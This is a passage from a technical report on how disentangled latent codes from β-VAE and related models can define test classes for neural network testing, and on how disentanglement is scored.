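- *u* low, *v* high: light images, half of them wet
- *u* low, *v* low: dry images, half of them dark

Drawing one random test from each cell therefore has 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 equally likely outcomes. Only two of these cover all four combinations, so the probability of full coverage is 1/8. Four images drawn at random from the whole data set would cover all four with probability 4!/4<sup>4</sup>, or about 9%, so the partition hardly helps. Even at 10° the probability is only about 62%, because each cell's image has a one in nine chance of coming from a neighbouring combination.

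Taking more tests solves this particular problem. With five tests per cell, the probability of reaching all four combinations at 45° is above 99%. But the tester still could not identify a dark and wet cell, because no cell corresponds to that combination.

### Diluted failure rates

Suppose the network under test fails on 20% of dark and wet images and on no others. With aligned axes, one cell has a failure rate of 20% and the other three have no failures. With axes at 45°, two cells each contain half of the dark and wet images, mixed with an equal number of images on which the network always succeeds, so both have a failure rate of 10%. If the project accepted failure rates below 15%, the network would pass in all of these cells despite failing the requirement on dark and wet images.

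Dilution is worse when the condition is rare. Suppose the 20% failure rate applies only to images that are among both the darkest 5% and the wettest 5%. In a partition with 20 aligned intervals per axis, one cell contains exactly those images. If the axes are rotated by 45°, no cell has a failure rate above about 3%.

Dilution makes a rate look lower but has much less effect on the chance of finding any failure. Suppose the tester runs 14 images from each of the four cells. The probability of missing every failure is 0.8<sup>14</sup>, or 4.4%, with aligned axes and 0.9<sup>28</sup>, or 5.2%, with axes at 45°. With 56 images drawn at random and no partition, it is 0.95<sup>56</sup>, or 5.7%.

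### Coverage depends on the choice of axes

Rotating the axes also changes the *t*-way coverage of a test suite. At 45°, one image from the cell where both axes are high and one from the cell where both are low cover both intervals of each axis, so 1-way coverage is 100%. But both images may be light, the first with rain and the second without. Conversely, a dark, wet image and a light, dry image cover both halves of each factor, but if *v* is high for both, their 1-way coverage on the latent axes is only 75%.

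This happens because whether an image is dark depends on one factor, but that factor is spread across two latent axes. At 45°, an image is dark exactly when *u* is greater than *v*. With more factors and a general rotation, a condition on a single factor can depend on every axis.

This weakens the usual reason for testing only small combinations. Experience with ordinary software suggests that most failures depend on a few interacting parameters, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) uses such evidence to argue that high assurance doesn't require exhaustive testing. But that experience concerns parameters the tester can name, such as a file name or a pattern size. If a five-axis latent code is badly rotated, a failure that depends on two factors may depend on all five axes, and 2-way or 3-way coverage then doesn't guarantee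 a test that triggers it.

Testers can also choose from many axes. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021) takes its features from the internal activations of the network under test. Its tool offers principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. It also offers several ways to cut each direction into intervals. These options combine in so many ways that the study reports results only for broad families of combinations. Neither analysis would recover darkness and rain in the present example, because every direction has the same variance and *u* and *v* are independent at every angle.

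### Can smaller cells make up for mixed axes?

Enough small cells will approximate any region, whatever the axes. With the axes rotated by 45° and 20 intervals on each, there are 400 cells, and the line between dark and light passes through only 20 of them. Of the rest, 190 contain only dark images and 190 only light ones. The mixed cells hold 5% of the images, compared with half when each axis has two intervals. Rotation does not remove any information about darkness, so a tester could define "dark" as a union of small cells.

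The difficulty is again the number of cells. The dSprites models of Dola and colleagues have five axes, and dividing each into 20 intervals gives 20<sup>5</sup> = 3.2 million cells. Even if each of the 737,280 dSprites images had its own cell, they would occupy less than a quarter of the cells.

Cheng and Yan show that with 50 categories of two elements each, full coverage takes at least 2<sup>50</sup> tests (about 10<sup>15</sup>), while 2-way coverage, which covers only combinations of two categories, takes at most 4,900. A tester who relies on complete cells to compensate for mixed axes gives up this reduction.

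Someone also has to determine which cells correspond to dark images. This requires images already labeled for darkness, and the resulting class gets its meaning from those labels rather than from the latent axes.

### Where to put the threshold

Even if each latent axis follows one factor exactly, the position of an equal-probability cut depends on how common each condition is in the training data. If heavy rain appears in 2% of the images and the rain axis is divided into 20 intervals of equal probability, the top interval contains 5% of all the images, so at most 40% of the images in it can show heavy rain. Adding images from a rainier region would move the cut.

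Engineers set thresholds in physical units. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, a British Standards Institution specification, suggests 7.6 to 50 mm of rain per hour for heavy rain, above 2,000 lux for day and below 1 lux for night. These boundaries are partly conventional, and the specification lets the parties involved choose other rain bands. One of its examples, an off-road trial in London's Olympic Park, permits rain up to 10 mm/h. That limit falls inside the heavy band, so a tester for that trial would need a threshold at 10 mm/h instead of 7.6.

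Placing either threshold on a latent axis requires images with measured rainfall. Rain varies over seconds and over tens of metres, so Khastgir requires each intensity to come with its averaging time and area, and warns that the rain at the vehicle may be much heavier than the average.

### Factors that go round in a circle

Some factors don't fit on a line. The specification describes the sun's position as in front of the vehicle, behind it, to the left or to the right. If an encoder puts this direction on a single axis, two images with the sun one degree to either side of the direction where the axis starts should lie at opposite ends, even though they are nearly identical.

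A continuous encoder cannot do this, and neural network encoders are normally continuous. Let *f*(φ) be the code when the sun is at angle φ, and let

$$d(\varphi)=f(\varphi)-f(\varphi+180^\circ).$$

After half a turn, *d* has the same size but the opposite sign, so it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point two opposite directions have the same code, so they fall in the same interval, however narrow the intervals are.

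Two axes can represent the circle, for example with the cosine of the angle on one and the sine on the other. A high cosine means the sun is in front, and a low cosine means it is behind. But the middle interval of the cosine axis contains both images with the sun on the left and images with the sun on the right, and only the sine axis distinguishes them. Because the factor is now split across two axes, the code does not meet this report's definition of disentangled, although a tester could still define good classes by angle.

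Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, show that the codes from an encoder that tracks orientation must change abruptly near every symmetric image, even with several axes reserved for rotation. For example, an equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120°. If one corner has a tiny mark, the pictures before and after the turn are almost identical, but their orientations differ by 120°, so the encoder must give them clearly different codes. The theorem covers every possible image, so it doesn't rule out good results on a data set without symmetric shapes.

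Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained an ordinary variational autoencoder, a β-VAE and a related model called CCI-VAE on handwritten 4s in ten orientations, and in each model one axis mostly followed rotation. When they trained the same models on all ten digits, rotation affected many axes at once. Another model learned from pairs of images with a known rotation between them and had two axes reserved for rotation, but it still failed on some digits. On a set of 2,000 simple shapes, it often replaced the input with a different, stereotypical shape.

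Encoders can also fail when the circle is built into the latent space. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023) describes encoders with a circular latent space, trained on rotated L-shaped figures. Some arrange the images in a figure of eight instead of a simple loop before the last step projects the codes onto the circle, and the final codes then have jumps.

### Categories on a continuous axis

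Object type, by contrast, has no natural order. An axis can still separate types, and one axis in the dSprites model of Dola and colleagues has different intervals for different shapes. But equal-probability cuts may not fall between the types. Suppose three equally common shapes occupy the lower, middle and upper thirds of an axis, and the tester divides it into four intervals. Each outer interval contains only one shape, but a third of the images in each inner interval show a different shape from the rest. Three intervals would separate the shapes perfectly, but the tester would have to know how many shapes there are to choose that number.

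When a tester generates images from latent codes, a code between two classes can produce a picture halfway between two traffic signs, which may not be a valid test. Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, avoid this by giving the decoder the class label separately, so that the latent axes can mainly represent properties that all classes share, such as brightness and size.

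Another option is a model with discrete codes, such as the vector-quantized autoencoder that *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses to generate tests. Discrete codes suit categories better than a continuous dimension does, but someone has to compare each learned code with labelled examples to find out what it represents.

### Pure classes with mixed results

A class can match its condition perfectly and still contain both successes and failures. In the example with aligned axes, every image in the dark and wet cell is dark and wet, but the network fails on 20% of them.

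Hamlet and Taylor (1990) observe in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that when one input passes its test and another from the same class later fails in use, one can always say that a finer division would have separated the two. But the tester would have to know the fault to find that division in advance.

### Three uses of a test class

How much all this matters depends on whether a tester uses the class to spread tests widely, to give evidence about a named condition, or to locate a fault.

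Spreading tests widely does not require disentangled axes. In the calculation with 56 tests, rotating the axes by 45° raised the chance of missing every failure by less than one percentage point. Having a partition at all also helped only slightly. Hamlet and Taylor found the same in simulations of conventional programs, in which they varied the number of classes, the failure rates and the number of tests per class. In their main series, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as testing by class.

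Mixed classes did limited harm there too. In a further model, they compared fault-prone classes with failure rates of 90% to 100% against ones with rates of 20% to 100%. The less homogeneous classes made testing by class at most 22% less effective. They conclude that a partition helps to find failures only if it directs more tests to the regions where failures occur. There is no particular reason to expect this of a latent partition built without reference to the network, whether or not its axes are aligned.

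Evidence about a named condition has to meet much stricter requirements. If a safety engineer reports a failure rate for the "darkest 5%" of images, the class has to contain those images. Let *r* be the failure rate in the class and *p* its purity. The failure rate among the dark images in the class could be as high as *r*/*p*, if all the failures are on dark images. With the 40% purity of the top interval at 45°, a measured rate of 2% could mean a rate of 5% on those images. The interval and the condition each cover 5% of all images, so 60% of the darkest images lie outside the class, and these tests provide no evidence about them.

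This use therefore needs an axis that closely follows the factor, with a cut in the right place, or some other way to select the right images, such as labels. The tester also has to sample images within the class in proportion to how often they would occur in service. Hamlet and Taylor point out that tests chosen to provoke failures are not representative of daily use, so passing them gives little information about how often the system will fail.

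Locating a fault falls between these two. Speth and colleagues located a fault that they had deliberately introduced into a traffic sign classifier by mislabeling training images with bright surroundings, which affected about 10% of the images. They searched a 16-dimensional latent space for codes whose decoded images the classifier got wrong, then grouped these codes into clusters instead of dividing the axes into intervals.

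For the "no passing" sign, one cluster of 385 codes lay only 0.41 from the average code of images with bright surroundings. In a classifier without the planted fault, every cluster was more than 1.09 away. Decoding that 385-code cluster's centre produced a sign with a bright background. A tester looking for an unknown fault would have no such average to compare with and would have to recognise the common property from the pictures. The method also cannot find a fault that depends on something the latent space does not encode.

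Clustering can locate a fault even without disentangled axes, since it can pick out a group of failures that lies diagonally across several axes, but disentangled axes make the result easier to use. With aligned axes, the failures in the darkness and rain example fill one cell that already has a description, "dark and wet". With the axes rotated by 45°, the tester finds two cells with a 10% failure rate and has to inspect the images to see what the failures have in common. Hamlet and Taylor consider a class immensely valuable for debugging if nearly every input in it fails, especially if the class combines a condition from the specification with a property of the code. The code helps to locate the fault, and the specification indicates what to do about it.

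## How β-VAE and related methods separate factors

Evidence about a named condition requires an axis that closely follows one factor, but the ordinary autoencoder's objective doesn't reward such axes. From about 2016, researchers changed the objective to make them more likely without labelling the training images. Most of their methods penalize either how much information the code carries or how strongly its axes depend on one another.

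### A heavier penalty on the code

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, started from a constrained problem. The model should reconstruct the images as well as possible while the KL divergence between each image's cloud of codes and the prior stays below a limit. Turning the constraint into a penalty with weight β gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

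With β = 1, β-VAE is the ordinary variational autoencoder. Higgins and colleagues used β = 5 for images of chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They could not calculate the best value in advance, so they recommend choosing it by inspecting decoded images or by using a score that requires some images with known factors. The second method uses labels to select the model, but not to train it.

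*β-VAE* compares the models by changing one latent axis at a time and decoding the results into pictures. On CelebA, the ordinary VAE's axis for turning the head also changed the person's expression, glasses and gender. The β-VAE had separate axes for head angle, expression and hair style. A forerunner, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), describes a model with ten axes trained on simple two-dimensional shapes. With β = 4, five axes followed the generative factors fairly well and the other five returned to the prior. With β = 0, which removes the penalty, the factors were spread across all ten axes.

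A simple linear example shows what β does to a single factor. Suppose the factor follows a standard normal distribution. Let λ be the sum, over all pixels, of the squared change in brightness when the factor rises by one standard deviation, and let *s*² be the variance of the pixel noise that the decoder assumes. One axis follows the factor. Its codes have a total variance of 1, of which σ² is the variance of each image's cloud. The average cost of the axis is then

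$$\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2s^2}-\frac{\beta}{2}\ln\sigma^2,$$

where the first part is the reconstruction error and the second is the KL penalty. The cost is lowest at σ² = β*s*²/λ. If λ/*s*² is no greater than β, this formula gives a variance of 1 or more. The cheapest choice is then σ² = 1, which means that the axis carries no information and the model ignores the factor.

Raising β therefore makes codes less precise and raises the threshold a factor must pass to enter the code. If λ/*s*² is 8, σ² is 0.125 at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = 4. The larger σ² also leaves less variance for the mean codes, so fewer images fall in the two outermost intervals of an equal-probability partition. With 20 intervals in this example, the share in each falls from about 4% at β = 1 to 1% at β = 4.

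The threshold depends on the product β*s*², so values of β are not comparable between models that measure reconstruction error differently. *DARLA* (2017) describes a β-VAE that compares images by their features in a second network instead of by their pixels. Its disentangled version used β = 1, and a deliberately entangled version used 0.1.

### Why the pressure might separate factors

The linear example doesn't explain why two factors should end up on different axes. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation based on overlap. A strong penalty makes the clouds of different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes receives a code that could have come from another image. The resulting reconstruction error is smallest when the two images look similar, so training favours codes in which neighbouring positions produce similar pictures.

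They demonstrated this with images of a blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary autoencoder spread the two factors over four axes. In some places a small step along an axis made the dot jump, and near the jumps the decoder sometimes drew two dots. With β = 150 the model used two axes and the dot moved smoothly.

Smoothness alone would still allow the axes to rotate. Burgess and colleagues suggest that axes line up with factors because factors differ in how much they improve the reconstruction, and the model can give each axis its own precision (a later section examines this mechanism). But they found that horizontal and vertical position in dSprites received equal shares of the code's capacity, so something else must keep those two factors apart.

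### Raising the capacity during training

Burgess and colleagues also measured the order in which factors enter a code. They gave a model the true factors of each dSprites image, and the model learned how precisely to transmit each one to the decoder within a total limit, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 5 nats it transmitted only position, and at about 6 nats it began to transmit size. The decoded images had the right position at 3.1 nats, and gained the right size at 7.3, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8.

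This suggested a training schedule, in a model now usually known as AnnealedVAE. Its objective replaces the β-weighted penalty with a target *C* for the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\gamma\,\big|\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-C\big|.$$

A large weight, γ = 1,000, keeps the divergence close to the target, *C*. For dSprites, *C* rose steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, so the model could learn position first and add the other factors later. On a coloured version of dSprites, different axes followed position, size, shape, rotation and colour, and the reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. For a set of chair images, Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that it was unclear what the axes should correspond to.

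The final value of *C* partly determines which test classes a tester can define. If *C* stopped rising at 10 nats during training on dSprites, the model would probably have latent axes for position and size but none for shape, so a tester could not define a class of hearts using intervals on those axes.

### What the KL term contains

β-VAE multiplies the whole KL term, but only part of that term concerns the relation between axes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split it into three parts. Let *n* be the number of a training image drawn at random, and let *q*(*z*) be the average of all the images' clouds, which is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. For any code *z* = (*z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>k</sub>), multiplying and dividing by *q*(*z*) and by the product of the single-axis distributions *q*(*z*<sub>j</sub>) gives

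$$\log\frac{q(z\mid n)}{p(z)}=\log\frac{q(z\mid n)}{q(z)}+\log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}+\sum_j\log\frac{q(z_j)}{p(z_j)}.$$

The last sum relies on the prior treating the axes as independent, so that *p*(*z*) is the product of the *p*(*z*<sub>j</sub>). Averaging both sides over images and codes turns the left side into the KL term of the objective and the right side into three quantities:

- the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much a code reveals about which image it came from
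- the total correlation, which measures how far the axes depend on one another and is zero only if they are independent
- the per-axis KL divergence, which measures how far the codes on each single axis depart from the prior.

For two normally distributed axes with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). This is 0.14 nats when ρ = 0.5 and 0.83 nats when ρ = 0.9.

The split also helps to interpret the capacity experiment on dSprites. Identifying one image among 737,280 takes ln 737,280, or 13.5 nats, and a code can't carry more information about the image than that. Rotation appeared at 23.8 nats, so if the experiment used the full data set, at least 10 of those nats were not information about the image. The total correlation was zero, because the data set contains every combination of factors once and the model added noise to each factor separately. The excess must therefore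 lie in the per-axis part, which means that the codes on individual axes were far from normal and that cuts based on the normal curve would have produced very uneven classes.

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, use a similar split to explain the main weakness of β-VAE. A higher β pushes the axes towards independence, but it also penalises mutual information, which the decoder needs. Kim and Mnih, and independently Chen, Li and colleagues, proposed penalising the total correlation more heavily while leaving the weight on mutual information at 1. The two methods have equivalent objectives and differ in how they estimate the total correlation.

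### Estimating total correlation from a batch

The total correlation is hard to compute because *q*(*z*) averages the clouds of all *N* training images, while each training step uses a batch of only *M*. In β-TCVAE, the method of Chen, Li and colleagues, the estimate at a code *z* drawn from the cloud of one image in the batch is

$$\hat q(z)=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}q(z\mid x_j).$$

Applying the same formula to one axis at a time gives the single-axis distributions. The estimate is too low by an amount that depends on how much the clouds overlap, and this overlap changes during training. If *z* lies only in its own image's cloud, with density *d*, the true value is *d*/*N* and the estimate is *d*/(*NM*). If every cloud has density *d* at *z*, the true value is *d* and the estimate is *d*/*N*.

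*A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) uses a better weighting, in which the image that produced *z* has weight 1/*N* and each of the other *M* − 1 images has weight (*N* − 1)/(*N*(*M* − 1)). The resulting estimator gives the right value in both extreme cases and has a lower variance than the second, unbiased estimator that Chen, Li and colleagues proposed.

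β-TCVAE did better than β-VAE on dSprites and on rendered faces, both in modelling the data and on the mutual information gap, a disentanglement score that the next section defines. On chairs it found the four properties that β-VAE had found and two subtler ones, the material and the rotation of a swivel chair's legs. Chen, Li and colleagues think that these two needed the extra information that β-VAE suppresses. The results also varied with the random starting point of training. Half of the β-TCVAE runs scored relatively high, while some of the others still did poorly.

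Chen, Li and colleagues identified 15 attributes by eye in the CelebA results, but some of them shared an axis. Moving one way along one axis added glasses, and moving the other way added a moustache. The two outer intervals of that axis could serve as test classes for glasses and for moustaches, but a face with both has no natural place on it. A test suite could therefore cover every interval without containing such a face.

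### Estimating total correlation with a discriminator

FactorVAE, the method of Kim and Mnih, trains a third network to measure the dependence between axes. At each step, the encoder produces a batch of codes. A second batch goes through a shuffle in which the values on each axis are exchanged among the images, separately for every axis. Each axis keeps its distribution, but any connection between axes disappears. The third network, the discriminator, learns to tell original codes from shuffled ones. If *D*(*z*) is the probability it gives that *z* is an original, then

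$$\text{total correlation}\approx\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\Big[\log\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}\Big].$$

If the axes are independent, shuffling does not change the distribution of codes, so the best discriminator always outputs 0.5 and the estimate is zero. If it outputs 0.8 for typical original codes, the estimate is ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. The encoder and decoder maximise the ordinary objective minus γ times this estimate. In practice the discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ.

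On dSprites, Kim and Mnih trained each model from ten random starting points. The best setting of FactorVAE averaged 0.82 on their own disentanglement score and the best β-VAE averaged 0.73, with about the same reconstruction error. Both methods found position and size but had difficulty separating rotation and shape, and neither captured shape reliably. On 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 rendered scenes with six factors, the two methods had similar best scores, and FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570). Both often failed to separate shape from size.

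Kim and Mnih stress that a low total correlation is necessary for disentangling independent factors but not sufficient. For example, it is zero if the code carries no information about the input. In the earlier example with darkness and rain, it is also zero however the axes are rotated, so the penalty is the same for aligned and rotated axes.

If the true factors are correlated, the penalty can be lower for the wrong axes than for the right ones. Suppose that darkness and rain each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Axes that follow them exactly have a total correlation of 0.14 nats, so with a weight of γ = 40 the penalty is almost 6. Axes that follow their sum and difference are independent, so their penalty is zero.

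Chen, Li and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem with rendered faces that varied only in pose, making some combinations of angles up to four times as likely as others. β-TCVAE still sometimes separated the factors, and did so more often than β-VAE, but less often overall than with uniform sampling. Some road conditions, such as snow and low temperature, are much more strongly related.

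### Penalising covariance

DIP-VAE replaces total correlation with covariance, which is easy to compute from a batch. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, start from the fact that the covariance of the codes has two sources:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[z]=\mathbb{E}\big[\Sigma(x)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}\big[\mu(x)\big].$$

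The encoder maps each image *x* to a distribution over codes with mean μ(*x*) and covariance matrix Σ(*x*). This matrix is diagonal, so it adds only to the variances of single axes, and any covariance between two axes comes from the mean codes. DIP-VAE-I penalises the squared covariances between the axes of the mean codes, and any deviation of each axis's variance from 1. DIP-VAE-II applies the same two penalties to the total covariance of the codes, which also includes the average of Σ(*x*) over images.

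The choice between DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II matters for test classes. DIP-VAE-I pushes the variance of the mean codes towards 1, which should bring the share of images in each interval closer to the share that the normal prior implies. But it also keeps every axis active, and Kumar and colleagues warn that it may split one factor across several axes if the model has more axes than the data have factors. DIP-VAE-II avoids this because an unused axis can get its variance from the encoder's distribution for each image. They recommend it when there are more axes than factors, but a tester seldom knows how many factors road images have.

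Covariance also misses some kinds of dependence. Suppose an image's value on the second axis always has the same magnitude as its value on the first, but a random sign. The covariance is zero, yet an image in an outer interval of one axis is always in an outer interval of the other. With four intervals per axis, eight of the 16 cells are always empty. A total correlation penalty would detect this dependence, and Kumar and colleagues note that their method could add penalties on higher moments.

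DIP-VAE still serves as a point of comparison. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) includes DIP-VAE-II in experiments on images, gene activity, wine and football statistics. The weight on the covariances had to be chosen separately for each data set and ranged from 0.01 to 5.

### InfoGAN

InfoGAN takes a different route, starting from a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator turns random numbers into images while a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, divide the generator's input into ordinary noise *z* and a few code variables *c*. A generator could ignore *c*, so they add a network *Q* that tries to recover *c* from the generated image, and they reward the generator when *Q* succeeds. The reward is

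$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\mid x)\big]+H(c)\;\le\;I(c;x),$$

where *H*(*c*) is the entropy of the code, a constant, and *I*(*c*; *x*) is the mutual information between code and image. Whereas β-VAE penalises information in the code, InfoGAN rewards it, but only for a few variables whose number and type the user chooses.

For MNIST, Chen, Duan and colleagues chose one ten-category variable and two continuous variables. The categories came to match the ten digits, and the continuous variables followed the digits' slant and width. After someone matched each category to a digit, the categories classified real digits with a 5% error rate. However, choosing ten categories already relied on knowledge of the data.

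InfoGAN was less successful on dSprites. Kim and Mnih used a more stable version of it, with four continuous variables and one three-category variable intended for the three shapes. The model learned only size properly, and it used the variable meant for shape to encode position. They had not tuned the network architecture extensively, which may explain part of the failure.

A tester also needs to assign real images to classes, but InfoGAN has no encoder trained to do this. *Q* can be used instead, but it learns from generated images, so its predictions may be unreliable for real images that the generator can't produce. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) combines InfoGAN's extra network with FactorVAE's discriminator, so that training keeps information in the code and penalises dependence between the code's variables.

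### Small and distant objects

In all the autoencoders above, a factor is encoded only if it improves the reconstruction enough. Most of them measure reconstruction pixel by pixel, so a factor that changes few pixels is less likely to be encoded, no matter how important it is for safety.

A distant pedestrian might cover 60 of the 307,200 pixels in a 640 by 480 camera image. If the pedestrian differs from the background by half of the brightness range, leaving the person out adds less squared error to the reconstruction than making the whole image uniformly brighter by two of its 256 grey levels. A model with limited capacity can therefore reduce its error more by making small corrections to the overall lighting than by drawing the pedestrian.

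The linear example shows how this depends on distance. Suppose all pedestrians in the images are equally far away and the factor is the brightness of their clothing. The number of pixels they cover falls with the square of the distance, and so does λ. The model keeps the factor only if λ/*s*² exceeds β, so the greatest distance at which it keeps the factor is proportional to 1/√β. If that distance is 60 metres at β = 1, it is 30 metres at β = 4 and less than 4 metres at β = 250. Real images aren't linear, so these figures only indicate the trend.

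If the code doesn't encode distant pedestrians, no choice of intervals can separate the images that contain them from those that don't. Suppose they appear in 2% of the images, independently of the factors that the code does encode. Then every latent interval and every cell has a purity of about 2% for the condition "distant pedestrian". A suite with one image in each cell would have full coverage, but each image would have a 98% chance of showing no distant pedestrian. Testers couldn't detect this gap from the coverage, because they discard uninformative axes before they count cells. Generating new tests from the cells wouldn't help either, since the code gives them no way to control whether the decoder's images include a distant pedestrian.

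*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) reports the scores of trained game-playing programs that received an autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the real frames. In Pong, the average score over 20 games fell from 14 to −8, because the reconstruction loss mostly ignored the small ball. In Atlantis, the score fell only from 108 to 95. The autoencoder was an ordinary one, so the ball can disappear even without a raised β. Penalising only total correlation, as β-TCVAE and FactorVAE do, avoids worsening this problem through a heavier penalty on information, but doesn't remove it.

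Evidence for the additional effect of β is less direct. One of Kim and Mnih's β-VAE models for dSprites used only three axes, for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and did not encode rotation. The order in which factors entered the code in the capacity experiment fits the same pattern, since turning a shape usually changes fewer pixels than moving it. Neither result measures the loss of a small object as β rises.

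In the Pong study, giving more weight to the pixels that most affected the program's decisions restored the score to 14. A tester could do the same with a pedestrian detector, but the weights would come from the network under test. If the detector misses distant pedestrians, their pixels may have little effect on its output, and the autoencoder would tend to leave out objects that the tests should include. Basing the weights on marked object positions avoids this problem but requires labelled images.

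### Quantised codes and diffusion models

More recent work changes the form of the latent code as well as the penalty. Latent quantisation restricts each latent dimension to a small set of learned values. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) presents FactorQVAE, which gives every latent dimension one of *K* discrete values and, like FactorVAE, uses a discriminator to estimate the total correlation. Discrete values suit factors such as shape, which the continuous models had failed to capture reliably.

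A tester could use the values directly as classes, without choosing cut points on a continuous scale. As with other discrete codes, someone would still have to work out what each value represents, and a model could use several values for one shape or one value for several shapes.

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image step by step, produce much sharper images than the autoencoders described here. Many, called latent diffusion models, first compress the image into a grid of codes and remove the noise there. Each position in the grid mainly describes one patch of the image, so an interval on one of its coordinates might mean "bright patch at the top left" but not "night". A designer can obtain axes for whole-image factors by adding an encoder that summarises the image in a short code and supplies it to the denoising network as a guide.

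This changes the trade-off with reconstruction, because the denoising network can add detail that the short code lacks. A sharp picture is therefore weaker evidence of what the code contains. If a decoded street scene contains a convincing distant pedestrian, the pedestrian may come from the code or from what the denoising network learned about streets in general. A latent interval could separate scenes with pedestrians from scenes without them only if the pedestrian comes from the code.

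Latent diffusion doesn't solve the problem of small objects either. *TOGBench* (2026), a benchmark for generating tiny objects in aerial images, explains that an object smaller than about 8 pixels may share a grid position with its surroundings. Such objects also contribute little to the training loss, and they can come out malformed or missing in scenes that otherwise look realistic. The paper proposes giving more weight to the grid positions covered by boxes around the objects, so someone has to specify where the objects are.

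## How disentanglement is scored

Researchers first judged disentanglement by looking at decoded images. Since about 2017 they have also computed scores, and new methods have often come with a new score. Almost all these scores compare the codes of a set of images with the true values of the generative factors. Let $v_1,\dots,v_K$ be the factors and $z_1,\dots,z_J$ the latent axes.

### One factor per axis and one axis per factor

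In a disentangled code, each axis encodes only one factor, and only one axis encodes each factor. Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed scoring these two requirements separately, calling the first disentanglement and the second completeness. Others, including Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues in their 2020 review *Measuring Disentanglement*, call them modularity and compactness.

A code can meet one requirement and fail the other. If a code represents the sun's direction by its cosine and sine, each axis encodes only one factor, but that factor takes up two axes. The CelebA axis that glasses and moustaches share encodes two factors, though each factor may use only that axis.

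Each latent axis must follow only one factor, because mixing factors lowers the purity of intervals on that axis. Two axes can both follow darkness without lowering purity, since an interval on either one still selects images by darkness alone. The position on an axis must also determine the factor's value, which it doesn't on a cosine axis because left and right share the same position.

Having one axis per factor matters when a tester counts combinations of intervals, because *t*-way coverage can miss a factor spread over more than *t* axes. Duplicate axes also distort the count. If two axes encode darkness identically and each has 20 intervals, only 20 of their 400 combinations can occur.

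### Holding one factor fixed

To compute the β-VAE score, introduced by Higgins and colleagues, an evaluator picks a factor at random, such as size, and generates pairs of images that match in size and differ at random in everything else. The evaluator encodes the images and averages the absolute difference between the two codes on each axis. An axis that encodes size should show almost no difference. The evaluator repeats this for many batches, and the score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the shared factor from each batch's averages.

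The weakness of the β-VAE score is that its classifier can combine axes. Carbonneau and colleagues built codes for eight factors in which each axis mixed one factor with the next. The score remained perfect even when every axis was an equal mixture of two factors, because the classifier could still recognise each factor by its own pair of axes with small differences.

To compute Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score, the evaluator fixes one factor at one value, encodes a batch of images, and divides the variance of each axis within the batch by its variance over the whole data set. Each batch gives one vote, for the fixed factor, to the axis with the smallest ratio. The evaluator then matches each axis to the factor for which it received the most votes, and the score is the share of batches that fit this matching. In *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), a constructed code with rotated axes had a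 β-VAE score of 0.96 but a FactorVAE score of 0.34, hardly more than the 0.33 of a random code.

### Comparing every axis with every factor

The other scores begin with a table that has a row for each axis and a column for each factor. Each entry measures how strongly that axis and factor are related.

The mutual information gap, from Chen, Li and colleagues, uses mutual information *I* and divides it by the factor's entropy *H*:

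$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j_k};v_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k}I(z_j;v_k)}{H(v_k)},$$

where $z_{j_k}$ is the axis with the most information about factor *k*. The gap is large if one axis has much more information about the factor than any other axis, so the score rewards one axis per factor. It doesn't penalise an axis that carries several factors. Suppose one axis has 18 separate levels, one for each combination of the three shapes and six sizes in dSprites, and no other axis carries either factor. With fine enough bins, the gap is a perfect 1 for both factors. But if the tester cuts this axis into four intervals, each one will mix shapes or sizes.

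Kumar and colleagues' SAP (separated attribute predictability) score applies the same idea to predictions. It measures how well each axis alone predicts a factor, then takes the difference between the two best results. Prediction is measured by the share of variance explained (*R*²) for continuous factors and by classification accuracy for categorical ones. This score is also higher when only one axis predicts each factor well.

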